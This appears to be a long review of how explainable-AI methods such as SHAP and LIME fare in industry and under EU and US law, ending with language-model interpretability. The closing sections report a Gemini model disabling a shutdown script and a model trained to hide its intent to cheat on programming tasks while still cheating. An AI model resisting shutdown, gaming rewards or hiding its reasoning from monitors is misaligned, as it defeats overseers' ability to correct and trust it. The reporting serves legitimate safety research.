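Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the manual for another package, encourages users to experiment to find a balance between accuracy and running time. That is difficult for a user who doesn't know the correct answer. The lender can at least explain the same refusals several times with different random samples, and increase the sample size until the top reasons stop changing.

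More samples don't help with the choice of background data, which is the set of applicants the software compares each case with. Suppose a simple model adds 0.01 to the refusal score for every £1,000 less that an applicant earns, and an applicant earns £30,000. If the lender compares the applicant with all applicants, who average £32,000, income contributes 0.02 to the score. If it compares the applicant only with approved customers, who average £45,000, income contributes 0.15. Both figures are correct, but only the second reflects how this applicant differs from people who got a loan.

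Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, found this sensitivity in a small language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. SHAP's results shifted with the background data and with small changes in text formatting. Integrated gradients, a method based on the model's derivatives, gave steadier results but needs access to the model's internals. Kancharla worked alone, tested one model and judged the explanations largely by eye, so the ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere.

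As with LIME, practitioners still lack guidance on which settings suit their purpose, one reason why Moshkovitz and colleagues want better foundations.

### Software that falls behind

An explanation tool has to read the model it explains, so it can break when the modelling software changes. *VitrAI* (2021), which describes a prototype for showing explanations to users, reports that two explanation libraries did not support version 2.0 of TensorFlow, a widely used package for building neural networks. Developers might have had to retrain existing models just to explain them.

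The interviewees of Dhaini and colleagues complained about poor maintenance in general, and the two most popular tools, LIME and SHAP, have been maintained differently. In June 2026, the *lime* page on piwheels, a site that distributes Python packages, still listed a version from 26 June 2020 as LIME's newest release. SHAP had no release between June 2022 and July 2023. During that time, volunteers repaired a copy of its code, which the project then merged into the original. The repairs included updates to keep SHAP working with five other packages. SHAP is active again, and more than two dozen people contributed for the first time to its release of 28 May 2026.

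Active maintenance also creates work for companies. In March 2024, SHAP changed the format of its results for models with several outputs, so a product built for the old format could fail after an update. Since November 2025, new releases have required Python 3.11 or later. A company that stays on an old version avoids these changes but misses corrections. In March 2025, the SHAP developers fixed a fault that produced wrong values for missing data in tree models built with newer versions of another package. Staff may not notice a fault like that, which makes it worse than a crash.

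Research can do little about this, since the work is mostly routine programming. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) examined related software that tests how models cope with attacks, and found that maintenance often meant keeping up with changes in other packages. Academics also get little credit for repairing an old method. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees suggested a shared platform for explanation tools, modelled on Hugging Face, where people publish and download models. This would make tools easier to find, but someone would still have to maintain them.

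### Translating the output

Explaining models to non-specialists was the most common challenge in the study by Habiba and colleagues, reported by 10 of the 14 participants. One called the knowledge gap "the biggest gripe in the industry". Data scientists could use LIME and SHAP with technical colleagues, but had no standard method for end users. An AI safety expert in the car industry doubted that charts were enough, and preferred to tell users how robust and accurate a system is. This is easier to understand, but it doesn't explain individual decisions, such as why someone's application was refused.

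Explanation methods may also need explaining. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), based on 15 expert interviews, describes a "double black-box", in which people without the right expertise understand neither the model nor the method that explains it. It suggests training as a remedy. Developers may need training too. Surveys of developers in *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) suggest that popular tools require considerable prior knowledge, but do not establish whether the tools reveal unknown faults or only support what developers already believe.

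Engineers may also lack the subject knowledge needed to interpret an explanation. Dhaini and colleagues give the example of a language-processing engineer who has to interpret explanations of a model's decisions on medical texts. The engineer can see which words mattered but may not know whether they make medical sense. Interpreting the explanations therefore takes time from both the engineer and a doctor, and they may have to repeat some of the work when the model changes.

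Researchers have designed dashboards for people without technical training, and language models can now put charts into plain words, though the experiment by Truss and colleagues showed only that readers felt they understood more. A fluent description is also no more accurate than the attribution it describes, so if sampling error has put the wrong feature first, the language model's description will give the wrong reason.

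### Fraud, private data and trade secrets

Security and privacy were the most common trade-off in the interviews by Habiba and colleagues. One data scientist described a system that detects fraudulent car insurance claims. If the insurer tells people exactly why it suspects them, an honest customer can correct a mistake, but a fraudster learns what to avoid next time. The data scientist accepted that some explanation might still be necessary to answer customers' concerns and for legal reasons.

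Different types of explanation leak different information. Data attribution could expose other customers, because it identifies the past loans that influenced a refusal. A counterfactual explanation reveals less, but each one marks a point where the model's decision changes. A competitor who submitted thousands of invented applications could use the answers to build a copy of the model. If the model is a weighted sum, a single explanation that reports the exact derivatives reveals every weight.

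Security researchers study such attacks, but a company can't determine from a general result how much it can safely disclose. A lender can limit how many explanations one person receives, round the numbers, or give broad reasons such as "too much debt", but all of these make the explanation less useful to an honest applicant. The lender can avoid much of the problem by giving full attributions to engineers and auditors and shorter reasons to customers, though this doesn't help an applicant who needs the details to contest a refusal.

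Confidentiality is not always a good reason to withhold an explanation. An outsider who learns how much a person's debt counted towards one refusal still knows little about the rest of the model. But if a company keeps the whole model secret, as with COMPAS, better explanation methods won't help.

### Does explainability cost accuracy?

Seven of the 14 practitioners interviewed by Habiba and colleagues said that making a model explainable reduces its performance. A data scientist who works on real-estate software said, "We have to scale down to make it explainable." Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees reported the same trade-off in models that process text. It troubled them less in low-stakes uses, where they could choose the better-performing model, and most in medicine and law, where they needed both performance and explanations.

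Rudin rejects this trade-off for tabular data. Much of the disagreement may come from differences in the kind of data, because the people Habiba and colleagues interviewed included specialists in audio, face recognition and autonomous driving. The real-estate example is harder to reconcile with Rudin's view, because property data are often tabular.

Rudin describes what the best simple model can achieve when a specialist team builds it, while practitioners describe what happened, or what they believe would happen, at their own company. Neither interview study measured accuracy, so it is unknown how many interviewees had built a good simple model before concluding that it was worse. A team without Rudin's expertise could lose accuracy with a simple model, even on data where a better simple model exists.

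"Explainability" can also mean either using a simpler model or explaining the existing one. Replacing a neural network with a short list of rules may lower accuracy. Running LIME or SHAP on the network doesn't affect its accuracy, because the model stays the same, although it takes computing time and the explanation may be wrong. A company that rejects SHAP because "explainable models are less accurate" has confused it with replacing the model.

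For tabular data, a company can test whether a simpler model is less accurate. The lender could train a neural network and a readable model on the same past loans and compare them on 10,000 later ones. A gap of one percentage point would mean 100 more wrong decisions, and the lender can estimate their cost and weigh it against the cost of explaining the network. For photographs, speech and text, the practitioners are probably right that simpler models are less accurate. But two people in the car industry told Habiba and colleagues that companies may use a complex model less because nobody can explain it.

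### Training, time and support

Even good tools need people with the time and skill to use them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" includes fairness, privacy and safety as well as explainability, so most of its totals are not specific to explanation tools.

They report that the use of tools has improved. Before 2022, participants often had not heard of the toolkits that researchers showed them. Since 2023, more practitioners have been using such toolkits at work and adapting them, for example by changing SHAP and LIME explanations to highlight the features that matter to a particular audience. Teams used to improvise their explanation work, but now they plan more of it, with stated goals and internal audits.

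The improvement may be smaller than Deng and colleagues suggest in their review. They cite the interviews by Habiba and colleagues as evidence of formal requirements and practices, but Habiba and colleagues concluded that industry lacks a standard framework, and most of their 14 interviewees had no standard practice. Later studies may also have recruited people who already knew more. One study in the review avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, which supports the trend in awareness but provides little evidence about explanation tools.

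Other problems have hardly changed. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that practitioners lack knowledge or training, and more than 120 report that companies put other AI work first. Staff often have to fit their checks into the product team's schedule, which leaves time for only a superficial look. Start-ups find this hardest. Some practitioners fear that explanation and fairness work will become box-ticking.

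More than 100 studies report that tools and guidelines are too general for the product. Hospitals, banks and newspapers have different rules and users, but most toolkits aren't designed for a particular field. They also focus on a finished model's outputs, although the fault may lie in how the data was labelled. Only 19 of the 161 papers propose something for a particular field, application or stage of work. Many of these proposals were designed with practitioners, which is promising but slow and may produce a tool that suits only one company.

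Academics also produced most of this evidence. Deng and colleagues found that 87% of the papers have at least one academic author and about 20% have an author from industry. Researchers used interviews in 106 studies and controlled experiments in only two. The review gives the share of studies with American participants as about 80% in one place and 38% in another. Interviews are a good way to learn that staff feel untrained, but they can't show whether a training course would lead to better explanations, or whether a team would use a tool more if it fit their routine.

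Practitioners report some success in persuading managers. Two studies in the review found that explainability work gained support once customers visibly asked for it, and others found that actual or expected regulation had a similar effect. Some practitioners argue that responsible AI protects a company's reputation and long-term profit, but several studies warn that managers who accept this argument may pay only for work the public can see.

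## What do laws and auditors ask for, and can current methods supply it?

Several laws entitle people to an explanation of a decision that a model made or influenced, and bank supervisors expect banks to understand the models they use. The main rules in the EU and the United States describe what the explanation should achieve and leave companies to work out how to produce it. None of them requires SHAP, LIME or any other method by name.

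| Rule | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15 | A company that makes an automated decision about a person must explain the logic to that person |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The developer of a high-risk system must make its output interpretable to the company that uses it, and make human oversight possible |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The company that uses a high-risk system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to the person affected |
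| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender must give a refused applicant the specific reasons |
| US guidance on model risk (2026) | Banks should check that a model is sound, and may use explanations to do so |

### A refusal over €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. Dun & Bradstreet sent a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. This information suggested that CK's credit standing was very good, despite the refusal. Dun & Bradstreet said that trade secrecy protected the rest.

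The dispute reached a court in Vienna. The court's expert thought the company should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave to each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year, so that CK could check the answer.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and a company can't use its model's complexity as an excuse. The Court added that it might be enough to tell the claimant how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result.

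Such an answer is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed for this purpose eight years earlier. However, the Court said only that the Austrian court could accept such an answer, so a counterfactual may not always be enough.

The ruling combines the two requirements that practitioners and academics already had for explanations: faithfulness ("actually applied") and simplicity ("concise"). The Court didn't say how to measure either one or what to do when they conflict, but it did say that the purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it. This purpose favours naming every input that could have reversed the refusal, since any of them might contain an error. A list of the largest Shapley values may leave out some of these inputs, as in the Wells Fargo example, where the letter omitted credit use.

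The CJEU also limited the use of trade secrecy. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't exclude all such information in advance, as Austria's did.

This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but having a loan officer approve each refusal may not exempt a lender that uses another company's credit score. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, describes a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

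### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by risk, and its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes assessing people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, the company that uses a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, and under Article 14, human oversight must guard against relying on the system too much. These duties concern the loan officer more than the applicant. The second duty is hard to meet with explanations alone, as shown by the fraud analysts who became more confident but no more accurate.

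Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives people such as loan applicants a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the company that made the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions made partly by a human. SHAP can supply only part of this explanation, because it can divide the model's score among its inputs but can't show whether the loan officer considered overruling the model or what else in the file mattered.

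Companies do not have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the requirements for systems listed in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

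The date for Article 86 is less clear. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* delays three sections of the Act, and Article 86 isn't in any of them. On a literal reading, the article has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those delayed, so an applicant who relied on it today might not succeed.

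One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to meet the matching requirement of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies still have no harmonised standard that defines when an output is interpretable enough.

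### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used neural networks to make lending decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders cannot just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

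The official commentary on Regulation B accepts various ways of choosing the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. This is easy with a traditional scorecard, which awards separate points for each factor and adds them up. In a model whose inputs interact, no factor has a score of its own, so the lender must assign one using a method it chooses, such as the Shapley value.

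The American duty is narrower than the European one in one respect, because the lender does not have to say what would have led to approval. "Length of residence" can be a sufficient reason, even if the applicant can't tell how long would have been enough. But the lender must give the actual reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

### What bank supervisors expect

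The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and it was the main American guidance on models in banking for 15 years. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. In its announcement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* mentions interpretability once, under "conceptual soundness", which means whether a model's design, assumptions and data make sense. Where it is impractical to assess the theory behind a model, a bank might use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others. So a bank could check a neural network against a simpler model without running SHAP.

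Much of the other evidence in the guidance doesn't depend on explanations either. Banks should compare predictions with outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid, and watch for changes in customers or data. Experts who are independent of the model's developers, and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed, should also criticise it. A feature-attribution chart can help these experts, but it can't make them independent or influential. Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees hoped that explanations would help them get through internal audits, and the guidance suggests that explanations would be one piece of evidence among several.

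The Federal Reserve text also treats complexity as a source of risk. This gives banks a reason to consider the readable models that Rudin recommends, but doesn't require them to use one. A bank that buys its model should still understand the design and the data behind it, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents, but the OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

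### From a SHAP chart to a letter

The example of the lender's refused applicant shows how much work it takes to turn a method's output into an explanation that would satisfy these laws. Suppose the lender operates in the EU and its model refuses anyone with a refusal score above 0.50. The applicant scores 0.72. SHAP compares the applicant with a typical approved customer, who scores 0.30, and divides the difference of 0.42 among five inputs. The lender fills in the last column of the table without SHAP, by running the model again with one input changed to the typical customer's value.

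| Input | Applicant | Typical customer | SHAP value | Score after changing only this input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | €12,000 | €4,000 | +0.18 | 0.44 |
| Clerical code | 7 | 2 | +0.14 | 0.48 |
| Time at address | 6 months | 5 years | +0.07 | 0.65 |
| Income | €26,000 | €32,000 | +0.05 | 0.67 |
| Time in job | 9 years | 6 years | −0.02 | 0.74 |

The quickest way to write the letter would be to list the three largest contributions: debt, the code and time at address. If the aim is to help the applicant, time at address doesn't belong in it, because changing it would not have altered the decision. The code does belong, but an outsider wouldn't understand it. An employee might translate it as "missed payments", which the code tends to correlate with, but this applicant may never have missed one.

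As in the Wells Fargo example, the SHAP values are also misleading about what would help. With a typical level of debt, the applicant would score 0.44 and the lender would approve. But subtracting debt's SHAP value of 0.18 from the applicant's score of 0.72 gives 0.54, which suggests that the lender would still refuse. The two results differ because debt and the code interact. On its own, the debt adds 0.08 to the typical customer's score and the code adds 0.04, but together they add 0.32, which is 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects. SHAP splits this extra 0.20 equally between them, but changing either input to its typical value removes all of it.

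To give the applicant a target, the lender has to try smaller debts until the model approves. Suppose that happens at €5,500. The letter could then read:

> We refused your application mainly because of your debts of €12,000 and an internal code on your file. Our model would have approved the application if your debts had been €5,500 or less and all other details had stayed the same. It would also have approved the application if your file had the code that most of our customers have. You can ask us to check the code, and you can ask a member of staff to review the decision.

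The letter leaves out the typical customer, the three smaller contributions and all the decimals. An auditor might want these details, but few applicants would. SHAP did not provide the information after the letter's first sentence. The €5,500 figure comes from extra runs of the model, and the offer of a review comes from the law.

The letter does not guarantee that the next application will be approved, though a careless reader could take the €6,500 figure that way. By the time the applicant has repaid that amount, the lender may have retrained the model, and the applicant may have changed jobs or moved.

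The first sentence would cover most of what US law requires of a lender, although "an internal code" is probably too vague to count as a specific reason. The next two sentences are close to what the CJEU thought might be enough. Article 86 would also require the lender to say what part the model played and whether the loan officer considered anything else. Writing the letter would also show the lender that a clerical code is deciding who gets a loan. Even if the letter is well worded, the lender should still remove the code from the model and reconsider the refusals it caused.

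Language models can help with the wording, but one that receives only the SHAP values doesn't have the €5,500 figure and might invent one. An executive at an AI vendor told Evite and colleagues that the output of such systems needs constant manual checking. A developer at a bank in the same study warned that counterfactual explanations take "a very expensive search" if the model is big. The search takes little computation with five inputs but gets harder with hundreds.

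### What finance staff need and what researchers measure

A Dutch project called FIN-X compared the needs of financial companies with the qualities that researchers test. *Identifying XAI User Needs* (Kim, Maathuis and colleagues, 2024) searched five databases, found 73 papers that evaluate explanations in a user study, and collected from them 30 properties of a meaningful explanation. Eleven concern the explanation itself, such as whether it is compact or satisfying. Seventeen concern its effect on how people see and use the system, such as whether they find it honest. Only two concern results, namely whether people do the task better and whether they discover anything new.

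The researchers then interviewed five people at each of two companies. One lends to businesses. Its system estimates the chance that a credit request will be approved and shows the three factors that contributed most. The other supplies a system that looks for fraud in insurance claims and shows the top five factors. In both cases, an employee without technical training makes the final decision.

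Interviewees repeatedly raised three needs that the papers had hardly studied. The clearest was actionability, which only one of the 73 papers had evaluated. An engineer at the fraud company said that claim investigators understand why the model flagged a claim but then ask, "okay, but what do you want me to do with this?"

People at the fraud company also wanted the factors joined into a story, because a claim handler looks for a plausible way someone might have cheated, and five separate factors don't provide one. Nobody at the lending company asked for this, probably because approving credit is more like working through a list of conditions. Interviewees at both companies said that staff always add information the model doesn't have. A former risk underwriter called the system's output a very good starting point that also needed qualitative data. Article 86 requires an explanation of the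 decision, and because staff add this information, an explanation of the model alone is not enough.

The study is small, and it probably exaggerates how much researchers neglect action. Kim, Maathuis and colleagues searched for papers that describe explanations as meaningful, trustworthy, understandable or interpretable, so they could have missed work on counterfactuals that uses none of these words. At the fraud company, they interviewed only developers and consultants, who spoke for the claim handlers. They also could not tell which properties practitioners neglect, because an interviewee who doesn't mention a property may still care about it.

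They left legal requirements for a later part of the project, and none of the 30 properties on their list is whether a person affected by a decision could find an error in it or contest it. The CJEU considers enabling people to do this the main purpose of the explanation. To test whether explanations help people find errors, researchers could plant an error in each of 100 files, give the people concerned different kinds of letter explaining the decision, and count how many find the error.

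### Experts on the AI Act

For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) asked experts whether explanation methods could meet the AI Act's requirements. They contacted 50 people in law, policy and AI development and, between December 2024 and March 2025, interviewed the eight who agreed. All eight were based in Europe, and most worked for consultancies or AI companies.

The experts complained mainly that the Act is vague. One said that it does not specify what counts as transparent or interpretable. Several feared that companies would respond with superficial explanations that meet the Act's wording without helping anyone. They also said that few companies have staff who can use explanation tools properly, and one called tools like SHAP too technical for most end users. They wanted sector-specific rules and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test systems under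 a regulator's supervision.

Eight interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and the interviewers may have influenced the answers. Their background note described explainability as essential to meeting the Act's requirements, which was partly what the study set out to examine. The interviews also took place before the EU postponed the high-risk duties. The interviewees' complaint about missing guidance still largely holds, because few standards have appeared since.

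According to Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, a 2025 analysis of European and German law by Fresz and colleagues concluded that different laws require different properties of an explanation, and that current methods often fall short, especially on faithfulness and on showing how certain an explanation is. SHAP values typically come without a margin of error, as they did in the refused-loan example. But a 2023 study by Panigutti and colleagues used AI that supervises exams as an example to show that a company can provide transparency and human oversight even if nobody can interpret the individual decisions.

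It would be a mistake for the law to name an explanation method while researchers still disagree about what the methods measure, even though naming one would make compliance easier to check. If the law named SHAP, for example, a company could produce a SHAP chart for every refusal and be safe from criticism, even if applicants learned little from the charts. A standard could instead require explanations that an auditor can test. If a lender says that lower debt would have led to approval, an auditor should be able to enter the lower debt and see the model approve. Lenders can already run this test on a statement about a single change, but nobody has an equally simple test for a claim such as "debt accounted for 43% of the decision".

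### Why few people name compliance as a goal

Evite and colleagues asked finance professionals to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, and to explain their order. They used the rankings only to start a discussion and did not analyse them statistically. In their explanations, participants treated accuracy and compliance as conditions that a system must meet before anyone considers the rest. The consultant who certifies AI systems said that a financial system would not get approval without explainability.

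Two managers at one bank said that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority do not allow black-box models in decision-making. Evite and colleagues cite no rule for this, and neither the GDPR nor the AI Act contains such a ban. The managers may have been describing what they expect supervisors to accept. That expectation can keep a neural network out of a bank as effectively as a rule. Evite and colleagues also cite earlier research in which organisations avoided complex models because they feared a long approval process.

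Companies seem to worry less about explaining their models where supervision is lighter. An executive at an AI vendor said that regulators in one weakly regulated market don't really ask how a model works. In Asia, a developer's bank used opaque models with unusual data, such as how often customers log in to its app, and reported that its credit card base grew by 40%. A bank may think it would give up such growth under stricter rules, though the growth doesn't show that the models were fair or that the new customers repaid.

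Evite and colleagues call accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding a trilemma, which suggests that a bank can have only two of the three. The interviews don't show such a limit. One manager said the models banks are allowed to use are so stable and predictable that accuracy is a solved problem.

Only 8.8% of the users of post-hoc methods in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey gave compliance as a goal, which seems strangely low if compliance matters this much. The most likely reason is that most of these users were academics, who don't have to explain decisions to rejected applicants.

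Even in a bank, people may not think of compliance as a goal. One of Evite's interviewees ranked it first and called it "a given anyhow". Another ranked it last because the tool was a prototype that already restricted the information it gave. Both could take compliance for granted, and the same may be true of a data scientist who says a project's aim is to debug a model.

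## How have large language models changed the gap?

The lender's model produces a score, as do most models that people explain with SHAP and LIME. Many companies now also use large language models, which generate text, and the explanation methods most familiar to practitioners are poorly suited to that output. Many of these companies rent the model from the lab that trained it and never see its internals. Labs such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic are companies too, but they can examine their own models in ways that their customers and most academics cannot.

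### From a single score to a page of text

SHAP divides a single number among the inputs, which for a refused loan applicant is the refusal score. Suppose the lender also uses a language model to summarise each application for the loan officer, and one summary describes the applicant's income as unstable. The officer may well want to know why the model described it that way.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The probability of a whole text is therefore a long product:

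P(text) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

It isn't obvious which number SHAP should divide among the input tokens. The lender could explain each token of the summary separately, but a 2,000-token application and a 300-token summary would yield 600,000 attributions, too many for anyone to read. It could instead explain the probability of the whole summary, but then the wording affects the result as much as the content does. If the model had written that the applicant's earnings seem irregular, the officer would have learned the same thing, but the probability and its attributions would have been different.

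The text a model generates also becomes part of its input. If the summary describes the income as unstable, the model may then recommend caution mainly because of the word "unstable". An attribution for "caution" would then point to the summary rather than to anything in the application.

Researchers have often avoided these problems by studying easier cases. Orgad and colleagues point out that many studies of language models' internal mechanisms examine the prediction of a single next token, whereas people use the models to write long passages. Findings about single-token prediction may not apply to longer text.

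A company can get around the problem by restricting the model's output. If the lender tells the language model to answer only "approve" or "refuse", the probability of "refuse" is a single score again, and the lender can alter the application and see how the score changes. This helps with decisions but not with summaries, letters or chatbots.

### What a company can do with a rented model

A company that rents a model sends text to the provider's computers and gets text back, sometimes with token probabilities. Many explanation methods need more than that, such as the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods need both, which restricts them to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Worries about the most powerful models motivate much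 of this research, yet those models are often proprietary.

| Method | What it needs | Company renting a model | User of an open-weight model | Lab that trained the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals, LIME, Kernel SHAP | Inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading the written reasoning | The reasoning text | If the provider shows it | Yes | Yes |
| Classifiers that read activations | Activations | No | Yes | Yes |
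| Influence functions | Weights and training data | No | Only if the data are public too | Yes |

Even the methods in the top row are awkward to use on a rented model. The company pays for every altered input it sends. Language models also usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers, and the company has to repeat each request several times to tell whether changing the input changed the answer.

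Companies that build on other people's models therefore rely mostly on evidence from outside the model. They test the product, have it cite its sources, log what it does, and read the reasoning it writes. Each kind of evidence is useful but incomplete. For instance, a citation lets a customer check a claim against a document, but it doesn't prove that the model got the claim from that document.

### Nineteen teams and their test results

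*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who work on products built with language models, in fields from healthcare to law enforcement. Most used models through a provider's interface. The study is about how teams evaluate whether a product is good enough, not about explanation, but it is relevant because the most common difficulty was that teams could see their product failing and couldn't tell why.

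Twelve of the 19 people began with what they called "vibe checks", in which they tried the product and judged the output by feel. In one elaborate check, the designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same prompt for many characters, asked whether each reply sounded like a real person, and entered a mark in a huge spreadsheet. Seventeen people collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts such as lawyers, and 13 tried automated tests. Nobody relied on the large public benchmarks to judge a finished product, and one software engineer described them as "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

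Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements. Some results were too vague. A woman who tried one team's chatbot found it patronising, and the team had to guess whether to change the tone, the persona or the length of the replies. Other results were precise but had too many possible causes. A product that answers questions using a company's documents contains a search system, a prompt and various settings as well as the model, and a data scientist said the fault might lie in a combination of six such parts. When one interviewee asked colleagues what they would do if the documents supported only half of the answers, the best reply was that they would "monitor for trends".

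Better explanations of the model would solve only part of this. Suppose the lender's chatbot quotes the wrong fee for early repayment. If the search system fetched last year's price list, the model worked correctly, and anyone who reads a log of the fetched documents will see the problem. Research on the model's activations would not have found it. If the search system fetched the right price list, the fault lies in the prompt or the model, and the company's inability to look inside the model matters only in that case.

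Van der Maden and colleagues advise teams to change one thing at a time and record the effect. This is sensible, but it misses faults that two parts cause together, just as removing one feature at a time can miss the cause of a refusal. Six parts with two settings each have 64 combinations. A team can try them all if it can measure success automatically, which many of these teams could not do.

The study also defends vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to language models rather than a stopgap until better measures arrive. That is convincing for qualities such as tone, but less so for the repayment fee, which has a right answer that software can check. The study relies on what people said they did. The interviews took place between February and May 2025, so teams may have better tools by now.

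### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

A customer who can't inspect a model's activations may still be able to read the reasoning it writes before its answer. This reasoning may not show how the model reached the answer, but it is easy to mistake for an explanation because it is in plain language and comes from the model itself.

A model's written reasoning can be a good source of guesses about why it behaves as it does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a set of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it couldn't tell whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown had priority, although the behaviour looked like an attempt at self-preservation.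 When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The explanation is believable because of this experiment, which a paying customer could also have done.

Without such a test, the reasoning is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. A model does a lot of computation to produce each token, and the text need not record it. If developers reward a model for correct answers, it can get the reward even when its written reasoning has little to do with how it produced the answer. The lender's language model might refuse an application because of the clerical code and then write a sensible paragraph attributing the refusal to debt.

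Training can also make the text less honest. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated how well the training had worked. The researchers therefore advise developers not to put strong pressure on what models write in their reasoning.

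The problem seems to be getting worse as models improve. Anthropic's interpretability team reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's (*Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked several properties that make it possible to monitor models, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of them are weakening. The problem is worst for companies that rent their models, because their only fallback is to test what the model does.

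### Academics look inside open models

Academic researchers have responded to language models largely by studying their internals, and mechanistic interpretability has been one of the fastest-growing topics at the main conferences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work whose contributors are mostly at universities, describes six research orientations. These include an "ambitious" one that aims at a complete account of a model's mechanisms and a "pragmatic" one that judges methods by practical tasks.

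In their survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They say in the introduction that it isn't clear that current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

Most academics can do this research only on open-weight models. They can examine these models as closely as they like, and others can repeat the work. But a bank that rents a proprietary model can't assume that the findings apply to that model, and the bank can't check. In this respect, academic research has moved further from what most companies can use, even though it studies language models, which companies are adopting.

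### DeepMind and Anthropic change course

The labs have full access to their own models, and for years their interpretability teams shared academics' goal of understanding networks completely. Two of these teams have now made that goal a lower priority.

Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, in the post that describes the shutdown experiment. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into candidate concepts. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the tool to be useful. The team also expected a classifier built on these concepts to handle unfamiliar data better than one built on the raw activity, but this mostly turned out to be false. The team still considers sparse autoencoders good for discovering things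 nobody thought to look for.

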